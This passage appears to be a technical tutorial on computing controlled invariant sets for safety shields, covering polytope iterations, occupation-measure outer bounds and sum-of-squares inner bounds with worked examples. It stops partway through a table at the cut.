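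In example A, cancelling an error e takes an input of 2e, so c = 2. With ε = 0.1, the iteration stops at R₄, which has a half-width of 1.0625, and the enlarged set has a half-width of 1.1625. The enlarged set is invariant for |u| ≤ 1.2 and |x| ≤ 2.2. It is a looser outer bound than R₄, but it comes with a working controller if the motor can supply the extra 0.2 of input.

If the limits are hard, the designer can tighten them by δ beforehand. With |u| ≤ 0.8 and |x| ≤ 1.8 in example A, the same procedure returns a set with half-width 0.9625. This set is invariant under the original limits, so it is an inner bound.

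For constraint and disturbance sets made of finitely many polytopes, the relaxed version always returns either an empty set, which proves that no shield exists, or a set that is invariant under the loosened limits. The second result does not prove that a shield exists under the original limits, and running it with a smaller ε may still return an empty set.

### λ-contractive sets

An older way to get an inner bound requires a margin proportional to the set. For λ between 0 and 1, a set S is λ-contractive if from every state in S some input puts the next state in λS, which is S shrunk towards the origin by the factor λ. The iteration becomes Rᵢ₊₁ = pre(λRᵢ) ∩ X. It stops when Rᵢ fits inside a copy of Rᵢ₊₁ enlarged by a factor below 1/λ.

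With λ = 0.9 and an enlargement factor of 1.1, example A gives the half-widths 2, 1.4, 1.13, 1.009 and 0.954. The iteration stops there because 1.009 is less than 1.1 times 0.954. From the edge of this set, full correction moves the state to about 0.908. The controller can pull the state inwards from every point of the set, which gives some protection against disturbances the model leaves out.

The guarantee that this method stops requires X to contain a convex λ-contractive set with the origin in its interior. Rungger and Tabuada give a two-state example in which X does not contain the origin, because the second state must be at least 26. Bertsekas's iteration raises this lower limit to 26.33, then 26.44, approaching 26.5 without ever reaching it. Rungger and Tabuada's two algorithms still work on this example. With the limits loosened by only 0.033, the relaxed version takes a few steps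 to compute a set that looks identical to the true one when plotted.

### What the iteration costs

In example A each step is a single division. With more states, the computer has to write down all the inequalities that x and u must satisfy together and then eliminate u. A standard method pairs every lower limit on u with every upper limit, so 20 of each can produce 400 new inequalities. Many of them will be redundant, but finding and removing them takes further linear programs. Geometrically, eliminating u projects a polytope onto a space with fewer dimensions.

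A polytope can also have a short description in one form and a very long one in another. In *Polyhedral Control Design*, a survey of these methods, Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2024) give the example of a cube in n dimensions, which has 2n facets but 2ⁿ corners. With ten states, that is 20 facets and 1,024 corners. They also point out that growing a set from the origin involves Minkowski sums, which add every point of one set to every point of another, and that computing these for polytopes is NP-hard in general. Even the first few steps can therefore be slow.

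Rungger and Tabuada tested the relaxed version on a model of a small rotorcraft with four states, two for position and two for velocity. They placed up to ten rectangular obstacles in its way and allowed disturbances of up to 20 per cent of its maximum acceleration. The number of inequalities can in theory grow exponentially with the number of steps, but they didn't see this in their tests. Every run finished with ε = 0.01. In one run with five obstacles, the stopping test passed after three steps.

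### Inner sets without iteration

If the computation is too slow, an engineer can avoid iteration by considering only simple patterns of future inputs. Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled invariant sets*, use input sequences that eventually repeat. They first apply a feedback that removes the effect of the initial state after a fixed number of steps, which is possible for every controllable system. From then on, the state depends only on recent inputs and disturbances, so the constraints repeat when the inputs do. The engineer can therefore replace infinitely many constraints with a finite list and write it down directly.

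In example A, the feedback u = −2x + v gives x⁺ = v. If the controller holds v constant, then from the next step on the state is v and the input is −v, so the limits require |v| ≤ 1. At the first step they require |x| ≤ 2 and |v − 2x| ≤ 1. These inequalities describe a polygon in the (x, v) plane. Its projection onto the x axis is [−1, 1], which is exactly the MCI set that the iterations only approach.

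An exact answer is harder to get for most systems. Anevlavis and colleagues prove that, without disturbances, the sets approximate the MCI set as closely as desired if the input sequences are long enough. The sequences are only used to prove that a state is safe, and the shield does not have to follow them.

The shield can also check a proposed action without the projection. In a system without disturbances, it can compute the next state and solve a linear program to determine whether any input sequence satisfies the list of inequalities. In example A, a next state of 0.9 passes with any v between 0.8 and 1, but a next state of 1.1 fails because v would have to be at least 1.2.

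When an engineer wants a description in terms of the state alone, projection takes nearly all the computing time. In *An enhanced hierarchy for (robust) controlled invariance*, Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method, in which inputs repeat from the start, on a truck pulling one to four trailers. They compared it with Bertsekas's iteration as implemented in MPT3, a MATLAB toolbox for polytopes. The table shows their results for inputs that repeat every two steps, including the time for projection.

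| States | Bertsekas's iteration | Repeating inputs | Share of MCI volume found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.06 s | 0.07 s | 96.4% |
| 5 | 4.52 s | 0.25 s | 91.1% |
| 7 | about 1,400 s, not converged | 1.12 s | unknown |
| 9 | over 3,600 s, not converged | 145 s | unknown |

Longer periods give larger sets but take more time. With five states, increasing the period from one step to five raised the share from 82.2 to 96.9 per cent and the time from 0.1 to 22.6 seconds. An alternative method that computes an ellipsoid took at most 0.17 seconds even with nine states, but the ellipsoid covered only 4.6 per cent of the volume with three states and 0.3 per cent with five. Differences this large matter for most shields, although volume is only one way to measure the gap.

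For seven and nine states, nobody knows how much of the MCI set the method found, because the iteration that would have given the answer didn't converge. An inner bound alone doesn't show how much the result could be improved.

Disturbances are the weak point because a fixed input sequence can't respond to them, so only the preliminary feedback corrects for them. In example A nothing is lost, since a constant v still gives the exact robust MCI set, [−0.8, 0.8], with |w| ≤ 0.2. The loss was severe in a model of a car's sideways motion.

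| Disturbance limit | Share of robust MCI volume found |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95.4% |
| 0.010 | 88.8% |
| 0.015 | 64.3% |
| 0.020 | 0% |

The robust MCI set lost only about 3 per cent of its volume between the first row and the last, so the empty result does not mean that no shield exists. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Anevlavis and colleagues, 2021) derives closed-form sets for controllers that react to disturbances that sensors can measure.

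Houska and colleagues describe another way to avoid iteration. A convex polytope is controlled invariant in a linear system without disturbances if each corner has an admissible input that leads back into the polytope. For any other point, the controller can blend the corners' inputs. If the designer fixes the directions of the faces and how the faces meet, a single convex program can find the largest invariant polytope of that type. The result depends on how well the chosen shape suits the problem.

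### Splitting a large system into parts

Some large systems consist of many small parts that influence each other only weakly. In *Compositional synthesis of almost maximally permissible safety controllers*, Liu and Zamani (2021) compute a separate safe set for each part with Rungger and Tabuada's algorithms. They treat the influence of a part's neighbours as a disturbance, assuming that the neighbours stay within their own constraints. If every part has a safe controller under this assumption, the combined controller is safe, because every part then stays within its constraints, as assumed.

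Liu and Zamani tested this on a line of six vehicles following a leader. Each vehicle had two states, so the sets stayed two-dimensional although the whole system had twelve states. Choosing safe inputs took less than 0.01 seconds per step. They also looked for the largest disturbance, as a multiple of a reference size, for which each algorithm still found a controller. With 0.5 metres allowed between vehicles, the multiple was 0.04 for the inner algorithm and 0.06 for the outer one. With 12 metres, the multiples were 0.39 and 0.41. For these local problems, the two bounds on how much disturbance a shield can handle are close.

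They did the same for the strength of the coupling between vehicles, and at the wider spacings the inner algorithm tolerated 0.01 more than the outer one. The difference is probably numerical. It can't be a real advantage, because if an inner set exists, the robust MCI set is not empty and the outer algorithm must find a set too.

Splitting a system into parts can lose permissiveness even when each local safe set is exact. Take two copies of example A and let the second influence the first, so that x₁⁺ = 2x₁ + u₁ + 0.1x₂. The only bound assumed on the second state is |x₂| ≤ 2, so the first part must allow for a disturbance of up to 0.2, and its safe set is [−0.8, 0.8]. But the state x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 is safe, because u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 0 keep it there. So maximal local controllers do not always combine into the maximal controller for the whole system when the parts influence each other, although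 Liu and Zamani state that they do. A second pass can use the tighter bound |x₂| ≤ 1, which the second controller guarantees. This enlarges the first set to [−0.9, 0.9], which still excludes x₁ = 1.

### Choosing a method

For a system with up to about five states, it is usually best to run Bertsekas's iteration and a growing iteration side by side. The bounds approach each other, and the engineer can stop when the undecided region is small enough. If there is no good starting set for the growing iteration, the tightened algorithm can provide the inner bound. The relaxed algorithm is worth using when the limits have some slack, or when the engineer suspects that no shield exists.

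With more states, projection becomes the bottleneck, and an implicit set is a better inner bound as long as disturbances are small. Splitting the system makes sense when the coupling between its parts is weak compared with the inputs. Neither method bounds the MCI set of the whole system from outside, so the engineer still needs at least a few steps of Bertsekas's iteration.

Dropping inequalities whenever the list gets too long can reduce the computation in those steps. Dropping one enlarges the set, and a larger set has a larger pre, so every later set still contains the MCI set. Dropping inequalities is unsafe for an inner bound, because it may add states from which the system cannot be kept safe.

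All of this requires the sets to stay polytopes, which nonlinear dynamics generally prevent. Outside-in and inside-out iterations also exist for nonlinear systems, but *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023), for example, has to approximate pre(S), which it can do one region at a time.

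## Polynomial systems: outer bounds from occupation measures

For nonlinear systems, Korda and colleagues compute an outer bound with a single convex program instead of iterating on sets. They represent all safe trajectories at once by a measure, which turns the nonlinear dynamics into linear equations. The dynamics f(x, u) must be polynomial, and X and U must be bounded sets defined by finitely many polynomial inequalities, such as 1 − u² ≥ 0 for |u| ≤ 1.

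### Replacing trajectories with a measure

Suppose a controller keeps a system in X forever from the state x₀. Choose a discount factor α between 0 and 1, and give step t the weight αᵗ. The discounted occupation measure μ records how much weight the trajectory places in each region A of states and B of inputs:

μ(A × B) = the sum of αᵗ over all steps t with xₜ in A and uₜ in B.

The weights add up to 1/(1 − α), so the total is finite even though the trajectory never ends.

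In example A with α = 0.9, the total mass is 10. A controller that starts at x = 0.5 and stays there puts all 10 units on the pair x = 0.5, u = −0.5. A controller that starts at the same point, applies u = −1 once and then stays at 0 puts 1 unit on x = 0.5, u = −1 and 9 units on x = 0, u = 0.

Most ways of spreading weight over states and inputs don't correspond to any trajectory. To find out which do, take any continuous function v of the state and add up its discounted values along the trajectory:

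v(x₀) + αv(x₁) + α²v(x₂) + …

Everything after the first term is α times the same kind of sum, with each state replaced by its successor f(x, u). In terms of the measure,

∫ v(x) dμ = v(x₀) + α ∫ v(f(x, u)) dμ.

For the controller that moves to zero, the left side is v(0.5) + 9v(0). The right side is v(0.5) + 0.9(v(0) + 9v(0)), which equals the left side.

If the starting states are distributed according to a measure μ₀, then ∫ v dμ₀ replaces v(x₀). The equation must hold for every continuous v. It is linear in the unknowns μ₀ and μ, however nonlinear f is.

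Korda and colleagues also prove the converse. If nonnegative measures satisfy the equation and μ puts no weight outside X × U, then μ₀ puts no weight outside the MCI set. To prove this, they construct a controller from μ, which determines a distribution of inputs at each state. A controller that draws its inputs from these distributions has μ as its occupation measure. Every time step has positive weight in that measure, so if the state ever left X under this controller, μ would put some weight outside X × U.

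The volume of the MCI set is then the answer to a linear program:

maximise μ₀(X), the total mass of starting states, subject to the equation above for every v, with μ₀ no denser than ordinary volume.

The density limit prevents unlimited mass from being placed on a single safe state, so the best choice is to fill the MCI set evenly. In example A, the optimal value is 2, the length of [−1, 1]. One suitable μ spreads its mass along the line u = −x, where the input keeps the state constant.

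### The dual program and its certificates

A computer can't solve this program directly, because it has infinitely many unknowns and constraints. Its dual is more useful in practice. The unknowns are now two functions, v and w:

minimise ∫ w(x) dx over X, subject to

- αv(f(x, u)) ≤ v(x) for all x in X and u in U,
- w(x) ≥ v(x) + 1 for all x in X,
- w(x) ≥ 0 for all x in X.

Any v that meets the first condition is nonnegative on the MCI set. To see this, take a state x₀ in the MCI set and a trajectory from it that stays in X. Applying the condition at each step gives

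v(x₀) ≥ αv(x₁) ≥ α²v(x₂) ≥ … ≥ αᵗv(xₜ).

Since v is bounded on X, the last term tends to zero, so v(x₀) ≥ 0. No control can therefore keep a state with v < 0 in X forever, and the states in X with v ≥ 0 form an outer bound on the MCI set. On the MCI set w is at least 1, so the integral of w is at least the volume of that set. Korda and colleagues show that the two programs have the same optimal value.

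The condition on v must hold for every admissible input because the certificate has to show that no choice of inputs can keep the state safe.

For example A, take α = 1/2 and v = 1 − x². A little algebra gives

v(x) − ½v(2x + u) = (x + u)² + ½(1 − u²).

The right side is nonnegative whenever |u| ≤ 1, so v meets the condition, and no admissible control can keep a state with |x| > 1 safe. This identity gives the exact MCI set, which Bertsekas's iteration approaches but never reaches.

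The same inequality also limits how long the state can stay in X when v(x₀) is negative, because v(xₜ) ≤ v(x₀)/αᵗ eventually falls below the smallest value of v on X. In example A, starting from x = 1.01, v begins at −0.0201, at least doubles in magnitude at each step, and can't go below −3 inside X. The state must therefore leave X by the eighth step, though the true limit is the seventh.

### From functions to sums of squares

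To make the dual finite, Korda and colleagues restrict v and w to polynomials of degree at most 2k. The conditions must still hold at infinitely many points, and testing whether a polynomial in several variables is nonnegative is hard in general. But a sum of squares is always nonnegative, and a computer can search for one by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices without negative eigenvalues.

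They therefore replace the first condition by the stronger requirement

v(x) − αv(f(x, u)) = q₀ + Σ qᵢ gᵢ(x) + Σ rⱼ hⱼ(u).

Here the inequalities gᵢ ≥ 0 define X, the inequalities hⱼ ≥ 0 define U, and all the q's and r's are sums of squares, so the right side can't be negative on X × U. The identity for example A has this form, with q₀ = (x + u)², h = 1 − u² and r = ½. The conditions on w are handled the same way.

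A theorem by Mihai Putinar guarantees such a representation for every polynomial that is strictly positive on the set, though some polynomials that are only nonnegative there have none. The theorem requires the set's description to imply, in a certain algebraic sense, that the set is bounded. Adding a redundant inequality for a large ball containing the set meets this requirement. The representation may need a very high degree.

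The original program also has a finite version, which replaces each measure by its moments, the integrals of monomials such as x₁²x₂, up to degree 2k. It imposes conditions that the moments of every measure satisfy. For example, a measure on a line with total mass m₀, first moment m₁ and second moment m₂ satisfies m₀m₂ ≥ m₁². Some lists of numbers satisfy these conditions without being the moments of any measure, so the finite version may overestimate the volume but can't underestimate it. At each k, its optimal value equals that of the sum-of-squares program.

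As k grows, this common value never increases and converges to the volume of the MCI set. The volume of the outer set {v ≥ 0} converges to the same limit. The outer sets need not be nested, so one from a higher degree can contain doomed states that a lower degree excluded. Each outer set contains the MCI set, so the engineer should use the intersection of all of them. Even when an outer set's volume is close to the limit, the set can have thin spikes of doomed states that reach far from the MCI set.

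The optimal value can be much larger than the volume of the outer set. In example A with α = 1/2 and quadratic polynomials, the best choice is v = (1 − x²)/3 and w = (4 − x²)/3. The optimal value is the integral of w, which is 32/9, or about 3.56, but the outer set, where v ≥ 0, is the interval [−1, 1], which has length 2. The ideal w would equal 1 on the MCI set and drop to 0 at its edge, which no polynomial can do. An engineer can better judge an outer bound by measuring the set itself, for example by random sampling.

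The choice of discount factor α can also be decisive at low degrees. In example A with α = 0.9, the best certificate of the form c − x² has c of about 3.46 and excludes only the states with |x| > 1.86. Convergence holds for every α, and Korda and colleagues saw only marginal differences in their examples, for which they used α = 0.9. When the degree is low, trying several values of α and intersecting the results takes little computation.

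### A certificate for example B by hand

In continuous time, the weight at time t is e^(−βt) for some β > 0, so the total weight is 1/β. The equation for the measures follows from the rate of change of e^(−βt)v(x(t)), which is e^(−βt)(grad v · f − βv). Integrating over all time gives

β ∫ v dμ = v(x₀) + ∫ grad v · f dμ.

The first condition of the dual becomes grad v · f ≤ βv on X × U. Along any trajectory in X, it implies v(x₀) ≥ e^(−βt)v(x(t)). The right side again tends to zero, so v ≥ 0 on the MCI set.

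Unlike in discrete time, the theory lets the controller average the velocities that different inputs produce, as if it could switch between them infinitely fast. This can only enlarge the safe set, so the outer bound stays valid. Averaging changes nothing in example B, because the velocity depends linearly on u and U is an interval.

Now look for a linear certificate v = c − x₁ − bx₂ for the trolley. Since x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u,

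βv − grad v · f = βc − βx₁ + (1 − βb)x₂ + bu.

With b = 1/β the x₂ term disappears. The rest is smallest at x₁ = 1 and u = −1, where the trolley is at the right wall and braking fully. It is nonnegative there if c = 1 + 1/β². For β = 3 this gives

v = 10/9 − x₁ − x₂/3, with 3v − grad v · f = 3(1 − x₁) + ⅓(1 + u).

Both terms on the right are nonnegative on X × U, so every state with x₁ + x₂/3 > 10/9 is doomed. These states form a triangle in the corner of the square X where the trolley is close to the right wall and moving fast towards it. The triangle has vertices (7/9, 1), (1, 1/3) and (1, 1), so its area is ½ × 2/9 × 2/3 = 2/27. By symmetry, there is a second triangle in the opposite corner. Removing both leaves an outer bound of area 4 − 4/27, or about 3.852, compared with 3.667 for the MCI set.

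The state (0.9, 0.8), from which the trolley hits the wall even at full braking, lies in the first triangle, with v = −1/18. The smallest value of v on X is −2/9, four times as far below zero, so the trolley must leave X within (ln 4)/3, or about 0.46 time units. It actually leaves within 0.14. The trolley also cannot avoid the wall from (0.9, 0.5), but v is positive there, so this certificate does not rule that state out.

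The choice of β determines the area of the triangle, which is ½(1/β)(1 − 1/β)².

| β | Area of outer bound, with mirror image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.875 |
| 3 | 3.852 |
| 5 | 3.872 |
| 10 | 3.919 |
| All values combined | 3.833 |
| True MCI set | 3.667 |

Combining the certificates for all β excludes the states with x₁ > 1 − x₂²/4 and their mirror images. These states make up exactly half of each doomed sliver. No other linear v excludes any more, so finding more doomed states requires polynomials of higher degree.

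The spare distance 1 − x₁ − x₂²/2 is not a valid v, even though it is negative exactly on the doomed states with x₂ > 0. A valid v must decrease at any state where it is negative, but the spare distance stays constant under full braking.

Restricted to linear functions, the general program would not find the linear certificate. The average of a linear v over the square is its value at the centre, which is nonnegative because the centre is safe. So the integral of w is at least 4, and the program can do no better than v = 0 and w = 1, which exclude nothing. An engineer who knows which corner is dangerous can therefore find a better outer bound than the general program at low degree.

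### What the method found

Korda and colleagues solved example B at degree 8 and at a higher degree, with β = 1, and describe the bounds as fairly tight even at these modest degrees. They also tried a discrete-time double integrator with a much weaker motor, which needs about 40 steps to stop from full speed. In that system, about a third of the square is doomed. The bounds of degrees 8 and 12 were also close to the true set, which they computed by polyhedral projection.

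The method does not need the MCI set to be convex or even connected. For the filled Julia sets, which have fractal boundaries, they used degree 12 and found no significant improvement at higher degrees. They attribute this to writing the polynomials in monomials and expect a better basis, such as Chebyshev polynomials, to help. For another two-state system, with dynamics of degree 7, they used a v of degree 16 and a w of degree 8. The set {w ≥ 1} is also an outer bound, and it was about as tight with this w as with one of degree 16. The lower-degree w is a shorter polynomial, which is convenient if other software has to use the bound later.

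The controlled Hénon map, a three-state system in discrete time, shows how engineers can use outer bounds to compare designs. Its dynamics are

x₁⁺ = 0.44 − 0.1x₃ − 4x₂² + 0.25u, x₂⁺ = x₁ − 4x₁x₂, x₃⁺ = x₂,

with all states between −1 and 1. Korda and colleagues computed bounds of degree 8 without input and with |u| ≤ 1. The bound with input was larger, as they expected. Only for the system without input did they estimate the true set, by sampling starting states at random.

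Their largest example was an acrobot on a cart, which is a double pendulum mounted on a moving cart. Its six states are the position of the cart, the angles of the two rods, and the three corresponding velocities. One motor turns the joint between the rods and another pushes the cart. They computed bounds with only the joint motor and with both motors, and the bound with both motors was larger in the slice they plotted.

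A state outside the smaller bound can't be kept safe with the joint motor alone. If it lies inside the larger bound, adding the cart motor might keep it safe, but an outer bound can't prove that. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the bound for the machine with both motors contains the bound for the machine with one. It guarantees only the order of the optimal values. To show that the second motor helps, an engineer needs an inner bound for the machine with both. For systems without inputs, *Inner approximations of the maximal positively invariant set for polynomial dynamical systems* (2019) obtains inner bounds from the same kind of hierarchy.

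Korda and colleagues value accurate outer bounds for showing a system's performance limitations, for example in collision avoidance.

The acrobot can be treated exactly, without the third-order Taylor expansion behind these bounds, because a change of coordinates makes its dynamics rational (ratios of polynomials). *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to extend occupation measures to rational systems by adding variables and linear equality constraints that tie them to the original ones. For the acrobot, the sine and cosine of each rod's angle would replace the angle, and one more variable would stand for the reciprocal of the common denominator, giving nine states instead of six.

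### How the cost grows

Extra variables add a lot of computation. A polynomial of degree d in N variables has (N + d)!/(N! d!) coefficients, and the condition on v involves polynomials in all the states and inputs together.

| States plus inputs | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Degree 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (example B) | 35 | 84 | 165 | 455 |
| 8 (acrobot) | 495 | 3,003 | 12,870 | 125,970 |
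| 12 | 1,820 | 18,564 | 125,970 | 2,704,156 |

Computing the bound for the acrobot at degree 4 took 110 seconds with SeDuMi, a free solver, and 10 seconds with MOSEK, a commercial one. At degree 6, MOSEK took 420 seconds, and its solution was so inaccurate that Korda and colleagues did not report the bound. They state that the number of unknowns grows as (n + m)^d for n states and m inputs. When states and inputs total more than about six, they advise either accepting a low degree or moving to parallel, commercial or specialised solvers. Their timings are more than a decade old and faster machines shift the limit, but each increase in degree still multiplies the size of the problem.

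If the degree stays fixed, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, unlike that for a grid, so a crude outer bound can be feasible for a system far too large for a grid.

### How fast the bounds converge

An engineer can't choose a degree from a convergence proof alone. Korda and Henrion (2016), in *Convergence rates of moment-sum-of-squares hierarchies for volume approximation of semialgebraic sets*, studied the simpler problem of finding the volume of a set defined by known polynomial inequalities. This volume is the integral of a function equal to 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. The integral of the best degree-d polynomial that lies above this function exceeds the volume by at most a constant divided by d, but proving the required inequalities by sums of squares may take a far higher degree. Under a mild assumption about how far the approximating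 polynomials overshoot, Korda and Henrion proved that the hierarchy's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/log log d.

That guarantee improves very slowly as the degree grows. Ignoring constants, halving the error bound at degree 16 takes a degree of about 2,200, and halving it again takes a degree with 26 digits. Korda and Henrion think this rate is probably pessimistic.

Later work greatly improved it. The rates depend on the degree the sum-of-squares representations need, and *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* (2026) explains how a bound on that degree translates directly into a convergence rate for polynomial optimisation. *Convergence rates for the moment-SoS hierarchy* (Schlosser, Tacchi and Lazarev, 2024) used a newer degree bound to prove that the error in the volume problem falls at least as fast as d^(−1/(6m)) in m dimensions, if the set's description is well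 behaved. In two dimensions, halving the guaranteed error then requires multiplying the degree by 4,096.

Schlosser and colleagues also studied optimal control, where a controller minimises a discounted cost while keeping the state in a given set. If the optimal cost is a smooth enough function of the starting state, the error falls at least as fast as 1/log d, so halving the error bound requires squaring the degree d. If the boundary of the state set is also smooth, the rate is again a power of d, where m is now the total number of states and inputs.

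Neither rate applies directly to MCI sets. In the program for MCI sets, the function w must approximate a jump, as in the volume problem, and v must also satisfy a condition on the dynamics, as in optimal control.

Sharper rates exist for more specialised problems. For minimising a polynomial in one variable over a bounded set, *Convergence rate of the moment-SOS hierarchy for univariate polynomial optimization* (Henrion and Safey El Din, 2026) proves an error of order 1/r², where r is the level in the hierarchy, and shows that this power cannot be improved in general. *Specialized effective Positivstellensätze for improved convergence rates of the moment-SOS hierarchy* (Schlosser and Tacchi, 2024) notes that observed convergence is often much faster than the proved rates. An engineer can do little more than raise the degree until the intersection of the outer sets stops shrinking. Even then,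 the remaining undecided states could be due to the solver, the basis or a poor inner bound.

### Using sparsity

Large systems often have structure that makes the programs smaller. Schlosser and Korda (2020), in *Sparse decompositions of nonlinear dynamical systems and applications to moment-sum-of-squares relaxations*, consider systems without inputs. The counterpart of the MCI set is then the maximum positively invariant set, which is the set of states from which the system stays in X. They look for subsystems, which are groups of state variables whose motion does not depend on the other variables.

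Suppose a pair of states drives two other pairs, which don't affect each other or the first pair. The six states then split into two overlapping subsystems of four. If the constraints split the same way, the full system stays in X exactly when both subsystems satisfy their own constraints. At degree 8, a polynomial in six variables has 3,003 coefficients, while one in four variables has 495. Schlosser and Korda prove that the combined outer bounds still converge, and that the size of the largest subsystem determines how many variables the largest sum-of-squares polynomials need. Splitting helps most with branching structures such as power distribution networks, and helps little with a single long chain, because the last state in the chain depends on all the others.

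The bound from splitting can be loose when two subsystems share an input, because each may be safe on its own but require a different value of that input. For example, suppose x₁⁺ = 2x₁ + u and x₂⁺ = 2x₂ − u, with the limits of example A. Each state alone can stay in [−1, 1], so the split gives a square of area 4. But the sum x₁ + x₂ doubles at every step whatever the input, so the system can stay in X only if the sum is zero, and the true MCI set is a line segment of zero area. The square is still a valid outer bound, because any trajectory that is safe for the whole system is safe for each part, but increasing the degree will not shrink it to the segment.

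*Exploiting Term Sparsity in Moment-SOS hierarchy for Dynamical Systems* (2021) uses structure in the polynomials instead. Its method starts from a minimal set of monomials and enlarges it in steps, producing a series of programs that range from the smallest to the full one. Leaving out monomials can loosen the outer bound but can't invalidate it, because a sum-of-squares proof that uses fewer monomials is still valid.

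### Repairing solver error

Semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers, so the v they return usually violates its condition slightly. The states with v ≥ 0 might then leave out part of the MCI set. This is simple to fix if the engineer can bound the violation.

Suppose that βv − grad v · f ≥ −η everywhere on X × U, for some known η ≥ 0. Adding the constant η/β to v leaves its gradient unchanged and raises the left side by η, so v + η/β satisfies the condition exactly. The repaired outer bound is

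{x in X : v(x) ≥ −η/β}.

In discrete time, the same argument gives v ≥ −η/(1 − α), so with α = 0.9 the threshold drops by 10η. If the engineer uses w instead of v, and w ≥ v + 1 fails by at most θ, the threshold for w drops from 1 to 1 − θ − η/β in continuous time.

For the trolley, suppose the solver returns v = 1.11 − x₁ − 0.333x₂ with β = 3. Then

3v − grad v · f = 3.33 − 3x₁ + 0.001x₂ + 0.333u,

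whose smallest value is −0.004. So η = 0.004, and the repaired bound contains the states with v ≥ −0.00133. The excluded triangle shrinks from 0.0741 for the exact certificate to 0.0738.

With more complicated polynomials, the engineer has to bound η. If every variable lies between −1 and 1, no monomial exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the mismatch between the two sides of the sum-of-squares identity is at most the sum of its coefficients' absolute values. A matrix from the solver may also have a slightly negative eigenvalue −ε, and the supposed sum of squares can then fall to −ε times the number of monomials in its basis. If a constraint polynomial multiplies that sum of squares, the engineer must also multiply the shortfall by the constraint's largest value. The sum of these amounts is a safe η. If the threshold −η/β is below the smallest value of v on X, the repaired bound excludes nothing,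 and the computation needs a better solver or a lower degree.

The repair can also account for errors in the model. If the true velocity differs from its polynomial approximation by at most δ, and the gradient of v has length at most G, then using the true dynamics changes grad v · f by at most Gδ. Adding Gδ to η gives an outer bound for the real machine.

In discrete time, one can test the certificate directly on the true dynamics. Example A is the polynomial approximation of the system x⁺ = x + sin x + u, and its certificate is v = 1 − x² with α = 1/2. On the true system, the condition fails by up to 1.68, at |x| = 2. The repaired bound is therefore x² ≤ 4.36, which correctly includes all of X.

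## Polynomial systems: inner bounds from sum-of-squares programs

For polynomial systems, the inner bound that a shield needs is harder to compute than an outer bound.

The outer certificate had to satisfy its condition for every admissible input. An inner certificate has to show that each state in the set has at least one input that keeps the system there. Sum-of-squares programs can't express "at least one" directly, so they need a controller k(x) that gives one such input for each state.

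Suppose the set consists of the states with h ≥ 0, for some polynomial h. Under mild smoothness conditions, it is controlled invariant if

- h is negative outside X,
- k(x) is admissible wherever h ≥ 0,
- grad h · f(x, k(x)) ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, so that the state never moves out across the edge.

To turn the last condition into a sum-of-squares constraint, the designer requires grad h · f(x, k(x)) + λ(x)h(x) ≥ 0, where λ is a polynomial that can take either sign. The λ(x)h(x) term vanishes where h = 0. But h, k and λ are all unknown, and the constraint contains products of k with the gradient of h and of λ with h. In *Minimally Conservative Controlled-Invariant Set Synthesis Using Control Barrier Certificates*, Ebrahimi Toulkani and Ghabcheloo (2024) attribute the problem's non-convexity to these products and a similar one in the input condition.

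Searching for a controller and an invariant set together can be a nonconvex problem, as a one-state system shows. Example C is x′ = x³ + u, with |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ ¼. Its MCI set is |x| ≤ 0.63 (the cube root of ¼), because beyond that point x³ exceeds the strongest input. Suppose we want a controller u = −Kx and an interval |x| ≤ r that is invariant under it. The input limit requires Kr ≤ ¼, and invariance requires r² ≤ K. A gain K of 0.5 works with r = 0.5, and a gain of 1 works with r = 0.25. Their average, a gain of 0.75 with r = 0.375, fails because it would need an input of 0.28. In a convex problem the average of two solutions is always a solution, and the solvers in the previous section depend on that.

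### Fixing the controller

If the designer chooses the controller first, the products disappear. The closed loop x′ = f(x) has no input, and the task is to find the states from which it stays in X. If the controller would break the input limits in some part of X, the designer removes that part from X beforehand.

Antoine Oustry, Matteo Tacchi and Didier Henrion give a convex program for this task in *Inner approximations of the maximal positively invariant set for polynomial dynamical systems*. Its unknowns are again two functions, v and w:

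minimise ∫ w(x) dx over X, subject to

- grad v · f ≤ 0 on X,
- v ≥ 0 on the boundary of X,
- w ≥ v + 1 on X,
- w ≥ 0 on X.

The inner bound is the set of states in the interior of X where v < 0. This set is invariant. By the first condition, v can't increase along a trajectory that starts in the set, so v stays negative. To leave the interior of X, the state would have to reach the boundary, where v is at least 0. So the state stays in the set forever.

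As in the outer program, minimising the integral of w tightens the bound, here by enlarging the inner set. The program always has the solution v = 0 and w = 1, but this solution gives an empty inner set.

The discounted condition from the outer program, grad v · f ≤ βv, would not work here. Under it, a negative v would fall exponentially without limit while the state stayed in X. But v is bounded on X, so no state could have v < 0. Oustry and colleagues report that they could not use discounted measures for inner bounds.

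In example C, the controller u = −x/4 gives the closed loop x′ = x³ − x/4, which stays in X from every state with |x| ≤ 0.5. With polynomials v of degree 7 or less, the program finds only the empty set. At degree 8, it can use

v = −2 + 48x² − 156x⁴ + 185x⁶ − 75x⁸,

which is zero at x = ±1 and satisfies

−grad v · f = 600x²(x² − ¼)²(x² − ⅘)².

The right side is a square, so v meets the first condition. This v is negative for |x| < 0.221, and no v of degree 8 gives a noticeably larger interval around zero.

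### Is it the controller or the degree?

This inner bound covers about a third of the MCI set. The designer could try a better controller or a higher degree, and an outer bound for the closed loop helps to show which is worth trying. For example C, take v = ¼ − x² and β = ½ in the outer program. Then

βv − grad v · f = 2(x² − ¼)²,

which is nonnegative, so the controller u = −x/4 can't keep any state with |x| > 0.5 safe. The states between 0.5 and 0.63 are lost because of the controller, and no polynomial degree will recover them. The states between 0.221 and 0.5 may only need a better certificate. In a larger system some of these could also be lost to the controller, since the closed-loop outer bound may itself be loose.

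The result in example C depends heavily on the controller's gain. If the gain is too low, the controller cannot counteract the system's dynamics, and if it is too high, the controller soon requires more input than the motor can provide.

| Gain K | Limit from the dynamics | Limit from the motor | Largest invariant interval |
|---|---|---|---|
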